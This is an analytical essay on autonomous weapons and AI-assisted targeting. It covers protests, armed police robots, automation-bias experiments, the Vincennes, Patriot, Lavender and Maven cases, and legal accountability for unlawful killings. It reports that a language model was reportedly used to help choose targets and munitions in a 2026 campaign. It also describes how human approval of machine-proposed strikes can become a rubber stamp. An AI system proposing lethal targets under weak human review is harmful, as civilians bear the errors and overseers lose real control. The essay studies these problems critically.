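A crowd is harder to judge than a single suspect. Peaceful protesters may push, block roads, cover their faces, carry mock weapons, or wear helmets or gas masks. One person throwing a bottle doesn't make the people nearby violent, and someone who hits back may be defending himself. Human Rights Watch doubts that any training could prepare software for all these situations. The law also leaves little room for mistakes, because police may never use firearms to disperse a non-violent protest or fire indiscriminately into any crowd.

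The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, took a firmer position on protests than on policing in general. In 2019 it said that states should not use autonomous weapons unless they establish that doing so conforms with the right to life. In 2020 it said that police "must never" use fully autonomous weapons against people at an assembly if the weapons can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention.

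Such weapons might keep people from protesting even without firing. The philosopher Peter Asaro, quoted by Human Rights Watch, thinks the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power much as fear of the army does. If the machines also record protesters, a government could use the pictures to find them or their relatives later. Police in places such as France and Hong Kong have already used surveillance drones to record protesters.

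This chilling effect is a prediction, and nobody has measured it for autonomous weapons. The interviews from Waziristan give it some support, because people there avoided meetings for fear of drones. But those drones had already killed people at gatherings, including about 40 at a meeting of tribal elders in March 2011, so the comparison applies best to governments that have already attacked protesters.

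### Armed police robots so far

In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and took shelter in a college building. After hours of negotiation, police attached about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered the robot close to him and detonated the explosive, killing him. This was apparently the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone. In 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers involved.

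Officers chose the man and set off the charge, so the robot was not an autonomous weapon. It is difficult to say whether killing him was the last resort. The robot kept the officers out of his line of fire, which removed one reason to kill him quickly. But he had already killed five people, and the police believed he would kill more.

In November 2022, San Francisco's board of supervisors voted to let police use remotely controlled robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and other options were inadequate. The police had proposed using explosives, not guns. After public protests, the board reversed its decision a week later.

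Security forces have used machines armed with less lethal weapons more readily than those with lethal ones. In 2018 Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones onto Palestinian protesters near the Gaza boundary. In 2022 the Israeli army installed guns in the West Bank that can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps these guns track people, but soldiers fire them by remote control. Also in 2022, Axon, the company that makes Tasers, proposed putting Taser drones in American schools, but paused the project when most of its ethics board resigned. Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company, has since promoted piloted drones that could use pepper spray against a school gunman.

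In all these cases, a person decides or would decide whether to use force, so the right to life applies in the ordinary way and we can't learn from them how a machine would apply the three-part test. But the cases suggest that police may first adopt robots for rare emergencies, when few people object, and later want them for other work.

### Experiments with robots that give orders

Few experiments bear on how people behave towards a robot that guards or threatens them. In a 2016 study, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech filled a building with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed a robot meant to lead them out, though half had just seen it navigate badly. In 2019, Darci Gallimore and colleagues showed 200 people online a video of a guard robot using a non-lethal device on a visitor. The women trusted the robot more than the men did.

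The first study suggests that people may obey a machine too readily in an emergency, but its robot was offering help. In the second, people gave opinions about a robot that couldn't hurt them. Neither study exposed anyone to an armed machine, and making the threat realistic would be unethical. No sound experiment seems to have tested whether frightened people understand a robot's orders or would rather surrender to a person. Researchers could start safely in police training exercises, with volunteers playing suspects who face either an officer or a robot with a harmless training weapon.

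## Does a person who approves the attack really control it?

Human Rights Watch wants meaningful human control, the Pentagon requires human judgment, and the CCW text refers to both. All three positions are based on the assumption that a person who must approve an attack or can stop it will prevent at least some of the machine's mistakes. The evidence on this is mixed, and most of it comes from air defences and decision-support systems, where people have been checking machines for decades.

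### How people come to approve a mistake

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias, or undue deference to a machine. In an error of commission, someone acts on the machine's wrong advice. An officer might approve a strike on a "military lorry" although the video shows a bread van. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The officer might not look for a school bus because the software hasn't marked one.

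Supervisors may also stop paying attention and not look at the evidence at all, because someone watching a reliable machine can go for hours with nothing to do. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Making the software more consistently accurate could therefore lead its supervisors to make more errors.

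Frequent requests for approval can also make people less attentive. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical radiation machine that often stopped with unexplained error messages. Operators got used to pressing a key to proceed, dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the machine really malfunctioned, one operator kept restarting it and gave a patient repeated overdoses.

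Even an attentive officer who distrusts the machine may not have time to check it properly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how people use AI advice in pathology, the study of diseased tissue. Time pressure didn't make them follow wrong advice more often, but their performance fell by more than the lack of time alone would explain.

Training might reduce automation bias, and shorter shifts might help with attention, but neither makes twenty seconds enough time to check a target. An officer also cannot choose an option that the software has already discarded. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap", in which the commander sees a single "best" target and never learns that there were other plausible ones.

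### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft, to cross the Persian Gulf. The American cruiser *Vincennes* tracked it with Aegis, a network of radars and computers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew misread the data and concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter jet. Captain Will Rogers judged the airliner a threat and ordered his crew to fire two missiles, which destroyed it nine miles from the ship.

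The first official account repeated these errors. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found it had been climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475 miles an hour.

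Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported leaked findings that sailors under the pressure of combat had misread the radar data and passed false information to Rogers. The Pentagon disciplined nobody. But the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to modify the displays that showed information about approaching targets, and to test Aegis operators psychologically. The plan to change the displays suggests that their design had made the data easier to misread.

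Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement. They write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The inquiry's findings, as newspapers reported them, differ slightly, in that the crew seem to have misread the computer's data rather than decided it was wrong. Either way, 290 people would probably have lived if the crew had relied more closely on that data.

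### The Patriot batteries, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft after their software made mistakes. A Patriot battery uses radar to find incoming missiles and aircraft, and a computer to manage the launch of its own missiles. According to Breaking Defense, the batteries were in automatic mode during the first accident, so they fired at anything the software classed as a threat unless a person overrode them.

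On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The inquiry found faults in the identification logic, the procedures and the equipment, according to Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025). The Army then introduced safety measures to put people firmly in control, but a Patriot still shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot, even though Patriots had been launched only eleven times in all.

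John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of the Patriot missile system, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Such a crew can stop a launch but lacks the skill to know when it should.

Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), traces the *Vincennes* and Patriot accidents further back, to choices that procurement officials and contractors had made about software long before. In the Patriot's case, he blames a disconnect between the contractors and the soldiers who would use it, and argues that a better culture within the Army could not have prevented the malfunction. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts more weight on training and doctrine. It compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concludes that organisations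 can use the same technology in ways that either encourage or reduce automation bias. These explanations are compatible, because bad software can create a false target and an undertrained crew can then fail to notice the error.

The *Vincennes* crew should have relied more on their machine, and the Patriot crews less. Teaching every crew to distrust computers might therefore have saved the Tornado, but not Flight 655. A rule that a person must approve every shot would not have saved Flight 655 either, because Rogers did approve the shot.

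### Experiments with people who take advice from AI

The largest experiment involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from what the researchers described as an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

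People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, the advice may be right, so changing an answer isn't always a mistake. The participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to want help.

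In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it more.

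This is encouraging, but as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar, and earned bonus points in a course for completing it. They may also have cared more about telling aircraft apart.

The study's other main result is harder to interpret. The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that people distrust good advice more often than they follow bad advice. But this figure seems to include people who had already chosen the answer that the AI then recommended, and so had nothing to change. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it almost certainly isn't limited to rounds in which the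 AI's advice differed from the cadet's answer.

Bad advice had a much greater effect in the experiment reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The 135 participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, some marked as enemies and some as civilians. One picture then came back without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. It had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but when it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58% of the time. Their accuracy was 72% before the advice and 54% after the robot disagreed.

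Holbrook and colleagues did not intend their study to resemble real targeting. The participants couldn't look at the evidence again and felt unsure of their answers from the start. People in that position can reasonably listen to a partner who seems competent, although in this case doing so was a mistake.

Australian researchers found almost the opposite when people could see the evidence. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets twelve short films of a stranger near friendly soldiers and asked them to decide whether to shoot. The stranger might be holding a rifle or a camera, for example. Some films had labels that imitated the output of AI software. The labels made no statistically significant difference to the decisions, whether they were correct or incorrect. The researchers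 had warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may explain part of the result, and a test with 81 people could miss a small effect.

The experiment closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested a replica of a military decision-support system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

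According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation of the system's advice. Changing the interface in this way would then have a real benefit. But officers' willingness to approve a strike doesn't show that they can spot a wrong target, and an explanation that makes them trust good advice might also make them trust bad advice.

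These results are fairly consistent if people rely on a machine when they can't judge for themselves and resist it when they can. In that case, it would matter a great deal whether the reviewer has evidence that doesn't come from the machine. None of the experiments tested a reviewer on the hundredth proposal of a shift, with a commander waiting for more targets.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an account of Lavender, the Israeli software that scores people as possible militants. The account was based on interviews with anonymous intelligence officers. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarises its main claims that the army had used the software to select more than 30,000 targets with minimal human input, had ignored an error rate of 10%, and had bombed alleged militants in their homes. Other reports put the number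 of people flagged at 37,000 and said that officers approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds.

The army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. An article in JUSTICE, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, defends the army's practice. It says the army's standing procedures include several steps to confirm that each target is military, and that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. It also lists automation bias among the challenges these systems raise.

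Both sides agree that software helped the army find targets and that people approved the strikes. The time per target and the error rate come from anonymous testimony, and no outsider has been able to check them against the army's records. Written procedures don't settle the matter either, because they only describe what officers were supposed to do. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

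If they are right, automation bias may be the wrong explanation. An officer ordered to accept a 10% error rate is carrying out a commander's decision about how many mistakes are acceptable, not trusting a machine too much. Training the officer to be more sceptical would change little.

### Maven in the campaign against Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sources and uses AI to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in an American corps used it before 2026 to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

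The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Human Rights Watch cites reports that American forces used Maven together with Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Senior officials gave AI much of the credit for the campaign's speed and scale, and use of the system surged, according to Pentagon figures. Kahn and colleagues describe commanders receiving information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

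The use of AI is better documented here than in Gaza because officials have spoken about it openly. But there seem to be no public figures on how many of Maven's proposals were wrong, how long officers spent on each one or how many they rejected. Without these figures, nobody outside the military can tell whether the officers controlled the attacks or merely confirmed them.

Some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for mistaken strikes and civilian deaths. On the first day of the campaign, a strike reportedly killed more than 150 people at a girls' school in Minab, near the site of a former military facility. Some reports suggested that the targeting had relied on old satellite pictures, and the Pentagon said it was investigating. If the pictures were out of date, an officer who checked the proposal against them would have approved it however carefully they looked, because only newer evidence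 could have exposed the error.

### A hundred proposed targets a day

Suppose software proposes 100 targets a day and 10 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors approve two wrong targets a day, while reviewers who catch 20% approve eight. Over 30 days, that leads to 60 mistaken attacks in the first case and 240 in the second, even though a person approved every attack in both.

The army might respond by making the software faster or by making it more accurate:

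| Software | Wrong proposals a day | Wrong targets approved if reviewers catch 80% | Wrong targets approved if reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 proposals, 10% wrong | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 500 proposals, 10% wrong | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 proposals, 1% wrong | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With 500 proposals a day, even careful reviewers approve more wrong targets than careless ones did with 100. They would also find it harder to stay careful. If a proper check takes half an hour, 100 proposals take 50 hours, or seven officers on eight-hour shifts, and 500 proposals take 32 officers. One officer spending 20 seconds on each could review 100 in about 33 minutes, and an army short of staff will be tempted to work that way.

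In this example, more accurate software helps more than better reviewers. Careless reviewers using the best software approve fewer wrong targets than careful reviewers using the original software. But reviewers using the best software would see only one error in a hundred proposals, and would probably pay less attention over time. The army would then depend almost entirely on the software, and might not notice if its accuracy fell in a new city or after an update.

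Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't use time pressure as an excuse for skipping precautions if it created the pressure by choosing a faster system. That seems right for planned strikes on buildings, which can usually wait, but less convincing for a ship under missile attack, where the enemy creates the time pressure. The group wants states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until they have rules that keep the speed and number of proposals within what users can handle.

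Shereshevsky considers the number of targets a deeper problem than automation bias, one that arises even when every proposal is correct. The law permits armies to attack lawful targets but doesn't oblige them to, and in the past armies often couldn't find them all. In his example, human analysts might identify 100 targets in a year, while an AI system could propose 50 a day. An army could then cause far more destruction without breaking any rule. One remedy he and Shany discuss is to presume a strike illegal if it relied on such software and the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit. His argument about the number of targets is theoretical, and he acknowledges that an army intent on destruction might have attacked just as widely without the software.

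### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", using mission command as their model. They draw on Australian military doctrine, in which control is the narrower task of overseeing how others carry out orders. Command includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. They expect people to supervise growing numbers of increasingly independent machines.

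The proposal usefully draws attention to the decisions that matter most in the worked example: how many targets the software may propose, what error rate is acceptable and how many officers will check the results. A commander makes those decisions, and someone who approves the ninety-eighth target of the day decides much less. An officer who spends an hour making sure that only military lorries are on a road, then launches an autonomous drone over it for 20 minutes, may control the attack better than one who approves a lorry as a target on a screen every 20 seconds.

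But meaningful human control, as Human Rights Watch describes it, lets a person control an attack by limiting its time and area, so it doesn't require the close management that Hepworth and colleagues object to. Command also depends on trust, which they base on a subordinate's competence at the task. A commander can get to know a lieutenant over months and ask the lieutenant whether the orders make sense. The Patriot crews trusted their machine without good grounds. Command is therefore a useful addition to control, but a poor replacement for it unless the commander has good evidence of how the machine behaves in the conditions where it is being used.

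A rule that requires only a human signature is weaker than either. It records who approved the attack, which may matter when a court decides who is responsible, but an army could comply with it by spending 20 seconds on each target. A better rule would limit the number of proposals per reviewer, require some evidence from outside the system, and let the reviewer reject a target without justifying the delay.

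Armies could also test their reviewers by adding known false targets to the queue, with a safeguard to prevent any real attack on them, and recording how many the reviewers catch. An army that did this would know whether its reviewers caught closer to 80% or 20% of false targets.

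## Who answers for an unlawful killing?

Imagine that an officer sends an autonomous drone to patrol a valley road for two hours. The enemy uses the road for supplies, and the drone's target profile is a military lorry at the head of a line of vehicles. The road was empty that morning. An hour into the flight, a funeral procession leaves a village, led by an old army lorry carrying the coffin. The lorry matches the target profile, so the drone dives and kills eleven mourners.

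If a soldier had watched the procession and fired, a court could try the soldier. But nobody chose to attack it. The officer didn't know about the procession, the programmers had never heard of the valley, and a court can't try a drone. Critics call this an accountability gap, meaning that a court couldn't fairly or legally hold anyone responsible for the unlawful killing.

### How the argument works

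Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the idea that people answer only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. A machine's maker passes control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. If the machine works as described, the operator answers for the results, and if it doesn't, the maker does. Occasionally nobody answers and society bears the loss, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm.

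Matthias expected learning machines to make such cases common. A rover might learn on Mars which kinds of ground are easy to cross, then drive into a hole because of what it had learned. The operator didn't command it to do so, and the programmer couldn't have known what it would learn. Some machines also learn by trial and error while in use, so their mistakes are part of how they learn rather than a product defect.

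Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned this into an argument against using such machines in war. In his example, an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. His argument has four premises:

- The programmers aren't responsible for a choice they could neither predict nor control, just as parents don't answer for children who have left home.
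- The commander isn't responsible either, because the commander's orders influenced the machine but didn't determine what it did.
- Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
- A war is just only if someone can answer for the people killed in it.

Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unethical because an army would either wrong the dead by blaming nobody for an unlawful killing or risk punishing an innocent person by blaming the commander.

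### Testing the premises

The premise about programmers is strongest for a weapon that keeps learning in the field. If the software stops changing before launch, engineers can test the same version that the army will use. They couldn't have foreseen this funeral, but they could have measured how often the software mistakes old army lorries for ones in service. Sparrow accepts that programmers answer for their own negligence. He thinks that if they did the tests and told the army about the weakness, responsibility passes to whoever sends the weapon into battle anyway.

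Sparrow also concedes that a commander who uses a merely unpredictable weapon can answer for the deaths it causes, just as an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk of a stray shell and answers for the deaths. He thinks the comparison fails only for machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values. He likens these to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too young to answer for what they do. The funeral drone isn't such a machine, because it only compares vehicles with a profile that people gave it. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons, and most of those in use today probably are too.

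The comparison with child soldiers may not support the claim that no one is responsible for killings by autonomous weapons. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, the philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015) point out that few people doubt that Joseph Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for killings by the children whom their Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed in central Africa. Giving a deadly task to someone who isn't competent to do it is at least negligent, and they think the same is true of giving it to a machine that isn't competent.

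Responsibility also depends on the number of missions. Suppose a drone wrongly attacks civilians on one flight in 200. An army that flies 1,000 missions should expect about five such attacks, and the chance of none is under 1%. An officer in charge of a single mission can truthfully say that the mistake came as a surprise, but the general who approved all of them can't. This makes the general partly responsible morally, though not necessarily criminally. A general who orders 1,000 artillery strikes also knows that some shells will probably hit civilians.

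The premise that machines cannot be punished holds for now. An army could destroy the drone, but Sparrow argues that punishment must make the offender suffer, in such a way that we would owe the offender an apology if they turned out to be innocent. He adds that a machine capable of such suffering would matter morally as much as a soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would achieve nothing.

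Sparrow bases his last premise on respect. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. But he accepts that accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. His argument therefore holds only if this gap in responsibility is common, which depends partly on what the courts can do.

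### The officer in a criminal court

War crimes generally require wilful conduct. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof explains in *War Torts* (2016) that this usually means intent or recklessness. A reckless person isn't sure that something will happen but "accepts the possibility of it happening". An officer who was only careless may be denied a promotion, but carelessness alone isn't normally a war crime.

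If the officer knew about the funeral and sent the drone to attack it, the case is simple. The drone was the officer's weapon, and a court can convict the officer of deliberately attacking civilians.

Suppose instead that a colleague had warned the officer that funerals use the road and that the software can't recognise them. If the officer launched the drone anyway, that was reckless, and the Yugoslavia tribunal could have convicted on that basis. The International Criminal Court (ICC) requires more for a conviction. Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule applies. For a consequence such as the mourners' deaths, the accused must have meant to cause it or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. In 2009, in the case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, ICC judges read this to mean that recklessness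 is not enough. The officer might therefore be acquitted at the ICC but convicted in a national court with a broader rule.

If the officer had checked the road, read the test results and had no reason to expect a procession, there is probably no crime. Crootof calls this the hard case and thinks a court would be wrong to convict anyone. She also fears that making negligence a war crime would weaken a system of international criminal law that took nearly seventy years to build.

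One reply is that anyone who uses an unpredictable weapon is already reckless. That is true of an officer who sends a poorly tested drone over a busy town, and it closes much of the gap, since such launches are probably the most dangerous. But it doesn't cover the careful officer. Crootof points out that soldiers can also commit unexpected crimes, yet a commander isn't reckless merely for sending them into battle.

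### The commander's responsibility for subordinates

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commanders knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them, stop them or report them for prosecution.

The rule works badly if the "subordinate" is a drone. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) points out that a commander can be guilty under this rule only if the subordinate committed a crime, and a machine can't form the intent that a crime requires. The commander also can't punish a drone, and may not be able to stop one that reacts within a second or has lost its radio link. Article 28 still applies to the people involved. If a colonel learns that an officer has been sending drones to attack funerals and does nothing, the colonel can be guilty because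 the officer's acts are crimes.

It is harder to establish what the commander knew or should have known. The Yugoslavia tribunal required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry", while "should have known" in Article 28 seems to demand more care from commanders. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's mistake would put a commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot of the same model. The notice should cover every robot with the same software, because the funeral strike exposes a weakness that hundreds of identical drones may share. When a soldier shoots a civilian, the commander learns something about only that soldier.

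Human Rights Watch warns of an "accountability-free period" in which a robot could kill unlawfully several times before any commander had a duty to stop it. With a human soldier, a court can try the killer for the first death even if the commander knew nothing. A broad rule on what counts as notice to a commander would shorten the accountability-free period, but there would still be no one to prosecute for the robot's first unlawful killing. An army that avoided investigating its mistakes could also claim ignorance for longer.

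### The state and the family's right to a remedy

Holding the state responsible is easier, because nobody has to prove what an individual was thinking. Crootof argues that a drone's actions count legally as the actions of the state that uses it, whether lawyers compare the drone to a weapon or to a soldier. If a strike broke international law, the state owes full reparation, which can include compensation and an apology.

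The state may still call the funeral strike a tragic but lawful mistake, because the law of war judges attackers largely by what they could reasonably have known. The family also needs somewhere to bring its claim. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, without accepting legal liability. The families were compensated, more than seven years later, because their government pursued the case. If a government's drone killed its own citizens, their families would have no state to sue on their behalf.

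Human rights law gives families a right to an effective remedy. States must investigate serious violations, prosecute if they find enough evidence, and provide reparations such as compensation, rehabilitation and guarantees that the violation won't happen again. Failing to investigate can itself break the law. In its 2025 report, Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would deprive families of this right, partly because nobody can retrace how some AI systems reach a decision.

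That argument is convincing if the army keeps the software secret, but the right to a remedy doesn't guarantee a conviction after every death. A state could publish an honest investigation of the funeral strike, pay the families and ground the drones until engineers had fixed the fault. The families would have much of what they are legally entitled to, even if no court convicted anyone. Prosecutors can also sometimes examine the human decisions when the software is opaque. In the Zaporizhzhia case, a prosecutor could ask whether and why the operators sent the drone to a petrol station, without explaining every step of the software's processing.

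The CCW text of September 2026 leaves responsibility with people, so a government that accepted it couldn't blame an unlawful killing on the drone. But the text doesn't identify the responsible person. Because it isn't binding, it also can't create a new crime or give victims' families a right to sue.

### Suing the army or the manufacturer

A civil suit needs no proof of criminal intent, so it looks more promising. Human Rights Watch concentrates on the United States, which many people consider the best place in the world to sue. If American forces had launched the drone, the families would first face the government's immunity. Congress has waived it for many claims, but three exceptions to the waiver would probably protect the military here:

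- Courts won't review policy choices, which probably include the choice of a weapon.
- The government is immune for combat activities in wartime, even without a formal declaration of war.
- Nobody can sue it over harm that arises in a foreign country.

The relatives of the Flight 655 passengers sued the United States and lost because of the combat exception. The exception also protected the maker of the air-defence system that shot the airliner down, and the maker of a missile that hit friendly forces near the border between Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

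Contractors also have a defence against liability for a weapon's design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The defence is weaker if officials approved the design without really reviewing it or bought an off-the-shelf product. Makers of cheap commercial drones might therefore lose it, though the combat exception could still protect them.

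Even without these immunities, the families would have to prove a defect. A court can infer a defect when a car's brakes fail, but a drone that kills civilians may have worked as designed, because the law of war permits some civilian deaths. Courts have also been reluctant to treat faulty software as a manufacturing defect. The families could argue that the design was unreasonably dangerous, but they would need expensive experts to propose a safer one, and the government might refuse to release the software as a state secret.

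Suing the government may not be much easier in Britain. The Supreme Court there allowed relatives of British soldiers killed in Iraq to sue, but said the defence ministry would remain immune from claims over high-level policy and decisions made "in the heat of battle".

Making it easier to sue manufacturers would help families get compensation and might encourage better testing. But Human Rights Watch warns that armies might use autonomous weapons more freely if they expected the makers to take the blame. Balkin, writing about robots in general, thinks liability without fault could discourage innovation and may be inappropriate in criminal law.

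### Gaps that exist already

Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly reply that people often escape punishment too. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for shooting down Flight 655. In December 2021 it decided to punish nobody for the mistaken drone strike on an aid worker's car in Kabul, although people had chosen the target.

In a later article with the same main title, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) argues that the law of war has a built-in gap. People who deliberately attack civilians can be prosecuted, and states owe reparations for unlawful acts, but nobody is liable for unintended harm from a lawful attack, however many people it kills. If the funeral strike was a reasonable mistake, nobody would be liable to the mourners' families, just as nobody is liable to the families of people killed by a stray shell in a lawful attack.

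This reply shows that banning autonomous weapons wouldn't give every victim someone to blame, but the weapons could still make the problem worse. In Kabul, investigators could ask the people who chose the car why they thought its driver was a bomber. After the funeral strike, they could question the officer about the launch, but nobody could explain why the procession was targeted, because no person had chosen it. Such cases could also become more common if armies launched autonomous weapons by the thousand.

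### Deciding in advance who will answer

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, the philosophers Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for every action in a war. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do.

A general might sign a public statement before a weapon's first flight, accepting blame for any unlawful killing by the weapon, and resign if it later strikes a funeral. This would be less unfair than blaming an officer who had never agreed to take responsibility, and it would give the general a strong reason to ask for better tests. But a criminal court shouldn't imprison someone for a crime they didn't commit just because they promised to take the blame, so this arrangement would assign moral responsibility better than legal responsibility.

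Simpson and Müller divide responsibility in advance among several people, as engineers do with bridges. Officials decide how reliable a bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If a seven-ton lorry brings down a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. If the bridge falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, there may be nobody to blame.

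For the drone, officials would set a maximum error rate, the manufacturer would have to meet it, and the officer would have to stay within the approved conditions. The officer would answer for using the drone on an open road if the army had approved it only for closed ones, and the manufacturer would answer for faking test results. This is the most useful of the proposals for finding out who was at fault, because it gives each party a specific duty that investigators can check. It would suit accidents with several causes, like the Patriot's destruction of the British Tornado.

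Simpson and Müller accept that nobody would be to blame for some deaths. They consider these deaths permissible only if the weapon exposes enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human force would and its makers have reduced the risk as far as technology allows. They therefore replace Sparrow's demand that someone always answer for a death with a demand that the risk be fair. No field comparison of soldiers and autonomous weapons seems to show that any weapon meets the demand for fair risk.

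Armies can also punish carelessness without a criminal trial. Dickinson, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls the importance of administrative accountability "overlooked". An army could reprimand an officer who skipped a check, or remove the person who approved a bad update. Such penalties cover negligence that isn't a war crime, but the army would be judging its own people, and the victims' families might never hear the result.

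### Making states pay

Crootof's own solution, proposed in 2016, is to recognise "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which a victim can claim compensation, such as an injury caused by careless driving. Under her proposal, a state would pay for serious violations of the law of war even if no individual acted wilfully. She argues for strict liability, so a claimant wouldn't need to prove that anyone was careless. She compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which injured so many people by accident that courts had to develop modern tort law.

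This closes most of the financial part of the gap. The mourners' families wouldn't have to find the faulty line of code or show what the officer was thinking. But under the 2016 proposal they would still have to establish a serious violation, so they might receive nothing after a reasonable mistake. The 2022 version would make states pay for lawful harm to civilians too.

States would have to agree to such a system and create somewhere for families to bring claims. Crootof acknowledges that states have shown little interest in international tort law. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would accept a no-fault scheme like those that compensate people for vaccine injuries.

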